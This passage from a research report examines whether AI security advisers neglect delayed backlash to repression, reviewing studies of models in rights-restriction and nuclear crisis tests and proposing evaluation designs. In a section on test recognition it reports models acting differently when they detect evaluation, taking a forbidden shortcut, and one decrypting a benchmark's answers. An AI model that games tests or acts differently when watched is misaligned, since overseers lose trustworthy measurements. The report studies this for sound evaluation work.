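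In one of the unrest scenarios, the government cancels all leave and orders people to work overtime indefinitely to keep public services running. The researchers asked the models whether each action was acceptable. The models answered either with a number from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement) or with a paragraph that GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. For the main comparison, the researchers queried 11 models between June and October 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Mistral Medium 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

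In ordinary times, most models rejected severe restrictions. Civil unrest made them moderately more willing to accept such measures, and a natural disaster made them much more willing. By contrast, models accepted mild restrictions less readily during unrest than in ordinary times. A model that behaved this way as a security adviser would become more open to harsh measures when a government was facing protests.

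The study measured whether models rated an action acceptable, not what effects they expected it to have. A model could accept a curfew and still predict a backlash, or reject torture and still predict that it would frighten people into silence. The comparison between settings is also imperfect because GPT-4.1 wrote a new story for each combination of right, severity and setting, so the unrest stories differ from the ordinary ones in more than the unrest. With only one story per combination, just two of the 144 are about freedom of assembly during unrest.

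Models were most willing to accept limits on the rights to property, education and freedom of movement, and least willing to accept torture or the loss of the presumption of innocence. Since curfews and roadblocks restrict movement, an adviser with the same leanings might recommend them readily.

Language and instructions also changed the answers. Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most extreme case, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. When the researchers told Gemma 3 to act as a staunch defender of government authority, its average rose from 2.27 to almost 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 2.4 under the same instruction in English, but its answers changed more in other languages. A ministry that writes its own instructions for a model could therefore get quite different advice than the public gets from the same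 model.

For comparison, four computer science students rated 20 of the scenarios. Their average was 2.86, but one student averaged 2.10 and another 3.60. None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students when answering with a number, but nine did when writing paragraphs, mostly by accepting more restrictions. Four students who disagree this much are a weak benchmark, but the contrast shows that the form of a question can change a model's apparent position.

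Finding a restriction acceptable is also different from helping to impose it. Hussain and Vincent (2026) found in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* that a widely used chatbot often assisted with surveillance requests.

### Simulated crises between states

Most research on whether models recommend force uses imagined crises between states. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models of the time each ran a crisis among eight nations. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it. Elbaum and Panter later reused the study's design.

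In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, then chose its own. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the opponent comply. Yet no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. To calm a crisis, the models at most used less force. They were playing to win, which may have left them little reason to concede.

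GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost every game. Its typical peak escalation was 175 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. With a deadline, its typical peak was 900, and it won six of eight games. This looks like the gambling that Jarne Ornia and colleagues predicted for agents near the end of a short horizon, and it suggests that telling a model "we need quiet by Sunday night" could change its advice. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

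Payne's games also show models describing a danger and then acting as if it were not there. In one turn, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened a strategic nuclear strike. In another game, Gemini 3 Flash noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack. Gemini still forecast only another threat, and the game ended in a nuclear strike. A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal what produced its choice, but these cases show that a model can include an accurate warning in a planning document and still choose an incautious plan.

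The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight models recommended an action for the state making the decision. The researchers varied the state and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time.

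A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. That sounds close to random, but it isn't. A model that chose one option 85% of the time and another 15% of the time would give five matching answers only 44% of the time, because

0.85⁵ + 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.44

Even so, on 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a commander who asks once could get the less common answer without knowing it.

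The models' advice depended more on which state they were advising than on how the prompt was worded. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Telling the models that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option had effects of about eight percentage points at most.

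Fixed lists of options can also hide what a model would otherwise advise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation. A police planning tool with a fixed list could rule out negotiation in the same way.

Domestic protest differs from these crises in ways that affect backlash. A rival state has one government, which can respond the same day, while a protest movement grows or shrinks as thousands of people decide separately whether to join, some perhaps months later. The simulations leave out detainees' families, bystanders and residents who stop calling the police. A concession to a rival power may also invite further demands for reasons that don't apply to students asking for a change in the law. Governments also have legal duties to their own citizens that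 they don't have to a foreign army.

The rate at which models threaten nuclear war is therefore a poor guide to how often they would recommend mass arrests. Their inconsistency, sensitivity to deadlines and failure to act on risks they have described seem more likely to carry over to advice about protests, because those problems concern how a model chooses a response to a situation. None of these studies tests this with a protest scenario.

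### Could models overstate backfire?

A model might also make the opposite error and predict backlash too often. Lyall found that rebel attacks fell after shelling in Chechnya, but he noted a review that cites over a hundred studies of counterproductive violence. A model that learns by predicting text tends to repeat what many texts claim, even if the studies behind the claim are weak or mostly cover the same few wars.

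History books could add to the problem, because historians write far more about a crackdown that leads to a revolution than about one followed by ten quiet years. Suppose 30 of 100 crackdowns backfire, and each of those produces ten written accounts while each of the other 70 produces two. The training data would then contain 300 accounts of backfire and 140 of other results, so about 68% of the accounts would describe backfire, although only 30% of the crackdowns backfired. Prevented protests distort the record further, since a march that never took place may leave no account.

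The idea that models overstate backfire is a hypothesis. The studies above can't confirm it or rule it out, because none compares the models' forecasts with the results of real crackdowns.

Overstating backfire can do harm, even though the error favours restraint. A commander who is warned before every operation but sees a backlash after only a few will probably start to ignore the warnings, including the correct ones. The adviser might also recommend against mild and lawful steps, such as moving a march away from a hostile counter-demonstration, because its training text about massacres has led it to predict anger at any intervention.

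### Censored text and the language of the question

Official accounts often say that a crackdown restored order, while censors remove accounts of the anger it caused. A model trained mostly on the official version might therefore underestimate the risk of backlash.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Their six studies range from searches of public training data for state-coordinated media to training experiments and audits of commercial models. They found that such text is present in training data and can make a model's answers more favourable to the government that produced it. In the audits, which date from 2023 and 2024, commercial models also gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models were substantially better at completing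 phrases from state media. This suggests the influence may not have faded, although a model can memorise a phrase without giving answers that support it.

None of these researchers asked models whether a crackdown would backfire, so an effect on security advice remains a hypothesis. Samway and colleagues found that models were more accepting of restrictions in Chinese, which would fit this hypothesis. But acceptance was also high in Hindi, which Chinese censorship can't explain.

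The language of the prompt can change whether at least some models recommend force. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Its Japanese answers often mentioned the moral cost or the millions of lives at stake, although the prompt mentioned neither.

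Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. Claude recommended a strike 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% of the time when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check. The effect was far from universal, since five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs in every language. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised Claude's rate from 40% to 93%, so a small change in wording had a larger effect than the switch to Japanese in the first test.

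If the explanation is right, something similar could happen with repression, though nobody has tested this. A model trained on Spanish accounts of Chile under Pinochet might give different advice about a protest when asked in Spanish than when asked in a language whose newspapers could never report a crackdown.

Some models avoid the subject instead. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused more often when a request concerned China than when an otherwise identical request concerned a foreign or fictional country. These models were also more likely to refuse help with organising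 people than with expressing an opinion, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (Oversight Board, 2026) found that models on average refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about restrictive countries, compared with 14% for permissive ones. These studies measured refusals rather than advice. But a model that avoids discussing how protests form in China would struggle to explain how a crackdown there might spread them, and an official who relied on it might take its silence to mean there was little to worry about.

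### Training on approval

If developers train a model on commanders' approval, it could learn to leave out of its advice the backlash to repression that it would describe to a historian. This is also a hypothesis, and the closest evidence is mixed. In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback escalated the most, which suggests that ordinary feedback can make models more restrained.

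Einwiller and colleagues examined one small model, Olmo 3, at four stages of training. The later versions, trained to follow instructions, agreed with authoritarian survey statements more often than the original but rarely expressed authoritarian views in realistic tasks. Neither result shows what would happen if police commanders gave the ratings. Showing raters the simulated consequences of advice before they rate it, as Liang and colleagues did, might make a model less likely to leave out the risk of backlash.

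### Which models, and when

The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any model named in this table.

| Study | Models | Date | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 without human feedback, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 | Published January 2024 | Led nations in a crisis |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Published July 2025 | Led nations in a crisis |
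| Samway and colleagues | 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 | Queried June to October 2025 | Judged restrictions on rights |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Published February 2026 | Played nuclear crisis games |
| Einwiller and colleagues | 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast | Published June 2026 | Rated statements, chose actions, wrote texts |
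| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published August 2026 | Chose from fixed options in nuclear scenarios |
| Touchent | 9 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Published August 2026 | Advised one side in a board game |

Some evidence suggests that a company's newer models will behave like its older ones. Payne saw parallels between how models played the nuclear games and how earlier models from the same companies played a simpler game. But Jensen and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the versions they tested, and developers change their training methods often enough that a newer model could be more or less cautious.

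A test's rules, options and goal can affect how cautious or reckless a model looks even more than the model's version does. Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. In Payne's study, it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In Touchent's board game, it recommended a nuclear strike in every English run. A police force that gives a newer model its own instructions, intelligence reports and list of options will have a system that none of these researchers tested.

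## How to test for neglect of delayed backlash

A police force that wants to use an AI security adviser has to test its own system. A brief search, mostly of preprints, found no published evaluation of whether such a system neglects delayed backlash, though one may exist. The four designs below are therefore proposals: a simulated city, forecasts of real cases, matched requests, and a silent trial beside human commanders.

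### Tests that come close

The nearest published evaluation, *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026), tested versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions drawn from the manuals of the Korean National Police Agency. Police experts and an automated rater scored the answers for qualities such as logic, completeness and factual accuracy, using the manual's answer as the reference. The models did worse than the researchers had hoped, particularly at recommendations based on facts.

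Most of the test's questions concern criminal investigation. Adding more questions about protests would not enable it to detect neglect of backlash, because a manual records what the police currently recommend. If the manual's advice were to arrest organisers before a march, a model would score well for repeating it, whatever happened six months later. Calder and colleagues describe a wider lack of agreement on how to evaluate language models in policing, including which criteria and benchmarks to use.

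AI researchers have general tests of long-term planning. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model runs a simulated company for a year, over hundreds of turns, and some of its mistakes become costly only later. Of the 12 models tested in spring 2026, only three consistently ended with more than their starting capital of $200,000. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) uses "myopic traps", steps that look best at the time but lead to worse outcomes. Models that chose one step at a time often took these steps and rarely recovered. An adviser that fails such tests would probably neglect backlash too, but one could pass without having learned anything about protest.

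### A simulated city with a known backlash

In a simulator, the developers can set how strong the backlash is and when it begins, so they know the right answer before the test starts.

Simulations of rebellion often use *agent-based models*, programs in which many simulated people each follow simple rules. Joshua Epstein published an influential one in 2002. As *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest* (2024) describes it, citizens compare their grievance against the government with their risk of arrest. *VISA* (2026), a proposed standard for describing such models, gives the equations for one version:

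grievance = hardship × (1 − legitimacy)

P = 1 − exp(−k × ⌊officers / (1 + rebels)⌋)

P is the citizen's estimated chance of arrest, based on the officers and other rebels nearby. The half-brackets mean rounding down, and k is a constant. The citizen rebels if

grievance − R × P > threshold

where R is the citizen's aversion to risk.

Suppose a citizen has a grievance of 0.3 and a risk aversion of 0.6, the threshold is 0.1, and k is 2.3. With three officers and one rebel nearby, the ratio of officers to rebels, counting the citizen as a rebel, is 3/2. This rounds down to 1, which makes the chance of arrest about 0.9. Grievance minus risk aversion times the chance of arrest is then 0.3 − 0.54, which is below the threshold, so the citizen stays quiet. With three rebels nearby, the ratio is 3/4, which rounds down to zero. The chance of arrest is then zero, so the citizen joins in. According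 to *VISA*, the model needs this rounding to produce its long calm periods broken by sudden outbursts.

In these equations, an arrest removes a rebel but does not change anyone's grievance. The model in *Does Non-violent Repression Have Stronger Dampening Effects than State Violence?* (Dornschneider-Elkink and Edmonds, 2022) comes closer to what the test needs. It is based on interviews with dissidents about the Arab Spring in Egypt and Morocco.

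In Dornschneider-Elkink and Edmonds's model, each simulated person protests when their level of emotion exceeds their level of concern for safety. The emotions, which include hope, courage and solidarity with victims of repression, spread between people in the same place and partly fade overnight. People hear about protests from friends, on Facebook or by seeing them, and must travel from home through the streets to a central square to take part. The researchers simulated 100 days at a time, with one kind of repression in force for 30 of them, and repeated each set-up 20 times.

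| Kind of repression | Effect in the short run | Effect in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| State violence | Fewer protesters, but never none; in one condition, severe violence brought more protesters than mild violence | Largest increase |
| Street blockages | Among the largest falls | Some increase |
| Curfews | Among the largest falls | Some increase |
| Facebook cuts | Little change, because friends passed on the same news | Smallest increase |

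The long-run increases appeared mainly when protest was starting or growing, and did not appear when the square was already full or almost nobody was protesting.

Part of the result follows from the model's design, in which violence is the only kind of repression that raises emotions. Dornschneider-Elkink and Edmonds say that future studies need to check the model's patterns against real events. This seriously limits what we can learn about Egypt from the model, but it matters less for testing an adviser, because the test needs only a simulated city whose backlash the developers understand.

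The developers would have to lengthen the run, because 100 days is too short for a backlash that begins after a year. They would also need a setting for the delay, such as a rule that each arrest raises the grievance of the detainee's friends only after a chosen number of weeks. They could let the simulated people become angrier without protesting, so that the adviser cannot treat quiet as proof of contentment. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) describes a simulation with this feature, in which protesters who fail repeatedly and cannot dispute the outcome generally become inactive but more radical.

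Developers could instead use language models to play the citizens. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a simulator of this kind, includes a scenario in which a government chooses between repression strategies. The conversations might be more realistic, but the developers would lose control of the delay between repression and backlash, because the citizens' reactions would depend on what the models had learned about protest.

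### Varying the delay

The test would use delays of 0, 4, 12, 26 and 52 weeks. Suppose the adviser must decide whether to recommend a lawful month-long ban on marches. The ban prevents 40 protests, then causes 100 extra ones once the backlash begins, a net increase of 60. Each run lasts two years, long enough to include the whole backlash at every delay. The adviser's *shortfall* is the number of protests that follow its advice minus the number under the best available policy. Invented results might look like this:

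| Delay before backlash | Runs in which the adviser recommends the ban | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 0% | 0 protests |
| 4 weeks | 10% | 6 protests |
| 12 weeks | 40% | 24 protests |
| 26 weeks | 90% | 54 protests |
| 52 weeks | 95% | 57 protests |

The ban does the same total harm in every row, so the worsening advice must be due to the delay. This adviser's recommendations reflect backlash that arrives within a month but mostly leave out backlash that takes half a year.

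The developers would then vary the strength of the backlash. If the ban causes only 20 extra protests, it still reduces total protests by 20, and an adviser that always opposes bans has a shortfall of 20. If there is no backlash, that adviser's shortfall rises to 40. Without these weaker versions, an adviser could get a perfect score by opposing every ban.

For advisers that learn from repeated decisions during the test, developers should also record how many bans it takes before the advice changes. With a delay of 52 weeks and a ban every eight weeks, even a perfect learner with no prior knowledge would see six more bans start before the first backlash appeared. A fair test would compare the adviser with that learner rather than with someone who knew about the backlash from the beginning.

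Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, offer a template for such a test with a language model. They had GPT-5 nano play the mayor of a city of one million people for a simulated year. Each week the model received the number of new infections, forecast the next week's, and decided how far to restrict businesses. In the simpler of their two simulated worlds, adding a paragraph about feedback loops in epidemics cut total infections by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model cut infections by about half when the paragraph was included, but gave worse results when it wasn't.

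A paragraph on backlash might help a security adviser in the same way, but adding a summary of escalation research to Elbaum and Panter's crisis simulation made little difference. The epidemic paragraph also nearly gave the mayor the answer by stating that stronger shutdowns reduce infections.

Their mayor's memory could cause problems in a test of delayed effects. Each week the program showed it five past decisions, sampled at random with more weight on recent ones. A decision from 26 weeks earlier had about 7% of the weight of the latest one. An adviser with the same memory might never connect a backlash with the ban that caused it, even if the underlying language model could easily do so. Developers should therefore test the whole system, including its memory.

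Testers should also run a version with neutral labels, in which the ban becomes "treatment A" and the protests become "faults". If a language model does well only with the original labels, it is probably relying on what it has read about repression. If it does well with both, it can also work out a delayed effect from its observations.

An adviser that passes can account for delayed harm in a simulated world with rules like these, but it may not know how long backlash takes in a real city, because the developers chose the delay in the simulation.

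### Forecasting real cases

In a second test, the adviser forecasts the results of real repression. Natural experiments provide the best evidence for scoring these forecasts. For example, developers could describe South Vietnam's hamlets to the adviser and have it forecast the effect that Dell and Querubin estimated for air strikes. For each study, they would ask for forecasts over the periods it measured, such as a week, three months, a year or five years.

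Language models can forecast the effects of at least some policies. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

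Forecasting the effects of repression is likely to be harder, because they differ between places. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) found that models often assume a result from one setting holds in another where it doesn't. They gave 19 models the finding of one economic study and asked for the result of a similar study in a different setting. The models were right 88% of the time when the two results agreed, but only 44% when they differed. When the models weren't shown the first study, they got 56% of those differing cases right. An adviser that has just read about the shelled villages in Chechnya might likewise make a worse forecast for Vietnam.

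The best model in that study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 81% of the differing cases right, so the weakness is not universal. Developers could make the same comparison in a test of backlash by asking for each forecast twice, once with a study from another country and once without it.

### When the model already knows the result

Using published studies as test questions has a drawback because a language model may have memorized the results. Lyall's results on Chechnya, for example, have been public since 2009.

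Telling a model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to some questions in training, while other questions were about events too recent for any of them to know. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the questions they could have memorised. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap overall, and 33% for questions on politics and geopolitics, the subject closest to repression.

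The models' written reasoning did not help reveal the problem. After receiving the instruction, models trained to reason at length almost never mentioned later events, yet they had a larger gap than the other models.

Li and colleagues also considered whether the later questions were simply harder. They compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. One model's training data covered that quarter, while the other's ended earlier. The model that could have seen the answers forecast much more accurately, although the two were about equally accurate on events that neither could have seen in training.

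Removing names and dates may not work either. In *MemTrial* (2026), language models chose investments, and hiding the dates did not remove their advantage in the period covered by their training data. With the dates hidden, one model's choices beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month up to the end of its training data, then trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards.

Developers can at least check whether a model remembers the results it is asked to forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes asking the model separately whether it recalls which way a result went. If its forecasts are more accurate for results it is more likely to recall, memory is probably helping. An adviser that can search the web needs stricter precautions, because the answers to public tests leak into papers and blog posts. Anthropic reported in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus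 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) that its model had sometimes recognised a search test and decrypted the test's answers.

Unpublished results are the best remedy. Researchers who have finished a study of a recent crackdown could let developers collect the models' forecasts before the study is released. It would help to follow Vivalt, who gave the models no web access and excluded papers whose results had already appeared in talks, abstracts or news reports. But there may be only a few suitable studies of repression each year, and testing a five-year forecast requires either unpublished results on a crackdown at least five years old or a five-year wait.

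Altered cases are easier to produce. A developer could describe the repression of Moldova's 2009 election protests but swap the areas that had independent television with those that didn't. A model that bases its forecast on this description should predict backlash in different areas. If the forecast stays the same, the model may be reproducing the original study from its training data or failing to account for the role of the media. Nobody knows what would have happened in the altered case, so the test can check only whether the forecast moves in the direction that research suggests.

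Good forecasts of unpublished cases would be strong evidence that the adviser can tell when repression backfires, at least in countries like those in the test, but they would not show what it recommends.

### Cases where repression did not backfire

An adviser that always answers "it backfires" scores 50% on a set of cases in which repression backfired half the time. If the developers take whatever cases they find in the literature, and repression backfired in 24 out of 30, the same adviser scores 80%.

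Even an evenly split set can reward a simple rule. Suppose it contains 40 cases:

| | Backfired | Did not backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Results after one month | 4 | 16 |
| Results after five years | 16 | 4 |

An adviser that answered "no" to every question about one month and "yes" to every question about five years would get 32 of the 40 right, or 80%, without reading anything about the cases. With ten cases in each cell, the same rule would score 50%. Filling the cells evenly would be hard, because most studies of very long delays have found lasting opposition and few have followed successful suppression for as long.

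The set also needs cases in which researchers found no clear effect, since models seem to be particularly bad at predicting these. In the *EconCausal* tests, models correctly predicted 78% of positive effects but only 19% of results with no significant effect. Developers should choose large studies for this group, because a small study may miss a real effect if it has too few observations.

Thirty cases would be too few for a reliable verdict. On an evenly split set, an adviser that guesses at random has about a 5% chance of getting 20 or more right. If the developers set the pass mark at 20 for that reason, an adviser with a true accuracy of 65% would fail about half the time.

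### The same request with a different goal

A language model may recommend a ban because it fails to predict a backlash, or because the commander asked only how to keep Saturday quiet. A third test distinguishes these explanations by using pairs of requests that differ only in the goal or the period it covers. In one version the commander asks how to keep the city quiet this Saturday, and in the other how to keep protests low over the next two years.

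| Advice for Saturday | Advice for two years | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No ban | The model expects backlash but follows the narrow instruction |
| Ban | Ban | It doesn't expect backlash, or gives it no weight |
| No ban | No ban | It expects backlash, or avoids coercion regardless of the goal |
| No ban | Ban | It misread the request, or its answers are unstable |

When the advice stays the same, the developers can ask the model for a forecast. If it predicts backlash but still recommends a ban for the two-year goal, it is failing to use that forecast.

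An adviser that follows the narrow instruction can still be useful if it adds a warning. A commander who reads "a ban should keep Saturday quiet, but may bring larger protests in spring" can reconsider the goal. The developers should therefore score the warning separately from the recommendation. The test should also include measures that are unlikely to cause a backlash, such as moving a march one street away from roadworks. A model that warns of backlash in these cases too is probably reacting to words such as "march" or "police".

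The test could also vary the commander's own opinion. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used matched questions from users who leaned in opposite directions. In one example, Grok 4.6 argued against large-scale cancellation of student debt whichever side the user favoured. A security adviser might have the opposite fault and recommend whatever the commander already favours, whether a ban or talks.

Differences between the two versions could also be noise. Suppose a model recommends a ban in 12 of 20 runs with the Saturday goal and 8 of 20 with the two-year goal. Chance could easily explain that gap, but probably not a gap of 60 runs in 100 against 40 in 100. The developers should also use many different cases and ask for both free-text answers and choices from a list, since the format affected the answers in Samway and colleagues' results.

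If a model changes its advice when the goal changes, it can take a longer view when asked. Its forecasts could still be wrong, because the words "two years" may simply prompt it to mention backlash. It might also recommend something worse than a ban if severe repression would serve the longer-term goal, so the developers should record any proposal that violates people's rights, whatever effect the model forecasts.

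### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise a request that begins "You are advising a police commander" as a test and act differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being evaluated, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and other obstacles in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description of what the test measured had the opposite effect to the correct one.

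A small experiment with a newer model found a larger effect from adding one sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison uses one artificial task. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

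Anthropic's own audits suggest that models often recognize tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse.

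The developers of a security adviser could run every request in four versions: with no note, with a note that it is a test, with a note that the test is about delayed backlash, and with a note that the test is about decisiveness. If the adviser warns of backlash in 30% of runs with no note and 80% of runs with the backlash note, it evidently can give the warning, but a commander who doesn't ask about backlash would usually not get it.

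If a model recognizes that it is being tested, this should affect the matched requests most, because the model can easily guess which answer the developers hope to see. It should matter less for forecasts of unpublished results, since trying to please the developers doesn't help the model predict those results. In the simulator, a model might treat the city as a game and take risks it would avoid in a real city.

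### A silent trial

The fourth design uses real decisions. Each time a commander has to decide how to police a protest, the adviser receives the same information as the commander, recommends an option and forecasts the results of all the options. The program stores its answers, and no one involved in the decision sees them. Researchers then follow events for two years or more, using surveys and hospital records as well as police data.

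Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan write that testing AI policymakers in the real world is not yet feasible. A silent trial is less demanding because the adviser controls nothing. Its advice cannot lead to an unnecessary arrest or alter the records on which the researchers later judge it. The model can't have memorised the results, because they don't exist yet when it gives its advice. It is also less likely to identify the requests as a test, provided they look the same as in normal use.

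The main weakness is that researchers see only the results of the options the commander chose, so they can't score the adviser's forecasts for any alternative the adviser preferred. Comparing marches the force banned with marches it allowed would bring back the confounding that affects ordinary security records.

Choosing the police response by lottery would remove the confounding, but it would mean arresting people or banning marches for the sake of research. A state cannot justify detaining someone because they were selected at random. The people affected would not have agreed to take part, they could lose their liberty or suffer violence, and the knowledge gained might mainly help the government to control them.

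Randomising restraint is easier to defend than randomising repression. Suppose a force would normally send riot police to 40 marches a year, and its commanders agree that a light presence would also be acceptable. A lottery could assign 20 of these marches to the light presence. Some people would then face less coercion than they would have without the study, and nobody would face more.

Restraint can still put people at risk, since a lightly policed march might turn violent and harm shopkeepers or counter-protesters, who would not have consented to the trial either. An independent committee would need to exclude marches with a credible threat of violence and be able to stop the trial early. It should also check that the force does not send riot police to more marches just to create a comparison group. If the usual response is unlawful, the force should end it rather than continue it at half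 the marches for comparison.

The results could also be misused. If marches with riot police led to less protest over two years, a government might treat the trial as permission to use more force. Researchers would have good reason to refuse to run such a trial for a government that jails peaceful critics, even if every change made in the trial was towards restraint.

If the late effect were as hard to detect as the one in the forty-week example, the trial could need about 175 marches in each group. At 20 a year, that would take almost nine years. The force could pool its results with those of other forces, but the developers would probably still have replaced the model several times before anyone had an answer.

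Accurate forecasts in a silent trial would be the best evidence of the four that an adviser understands backlash where the force plans to use the adviser. They would still not show what happens once commanders start to follow its advice, because protesters may respond to the new tactics and commanders may use the adviser mainly to support decisions they have already made.

### Scoring knowledge, forecast and advice

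A single overall score would hide why an adviser failed. Suppose developers test three advisers on 20 invented cases from the simulator, where they can observe the result of every option. In each case, the adviser chooses whether to impose a lawful ban on marches, and the goal is to minimise protests over two years. In ten cases the ban backfires and adds 60 protests, and in the other ten it reduces protests by 20.

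The knowledge score is out of four. An adviser gets one point each for explaining why repression can backfire, giving a real case where it did, giving a real case where it suppressed dissent, and naming a condition that makes backfire more likely.

For the forecast, the adviser gives a probability that the ban will backfire. The developers score it with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the ban backfired and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the adviser says 80% and the ban backfires, the score is

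(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

An adviser that says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The advice score is the average shortfall, the number of extra protests per case compared with the better option.

| Adviser | Knowledge | Forecasts | Brier score | Advice | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 out of 4 | 80% when the ban backfires, 20% when it doesn't | 0.04 | Always recommends the ban | 30 protests |
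| B | 3 out of 4 | 90% every time | 0.41 | Never recommends the ban | 10 protests |
| C | 0 out of 4 | 70% when the ban backfires, 30% when it doesn't | 0.09 | Recommends the ban only when backfire is unlikely | 0 protests |

Adviser A has the best knowledge and the best forecasts but gives the worst advice. It may be following a narrow goal, and the matched requests could show whether it is. Adviser B warns against every ban, so its shortfall is smaller than A's, but its forecasts are worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Adviser C is a statistical model that can't explain anything, yet its advice is right in all 20 cases.

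A and B both choose the better option in exactly half the cases, so a count of correct recommendations would rank them equal. But A's developers should look at how it turns forecasts into recommendations, while B's developers need to give it more cases in which repression did not backfire.
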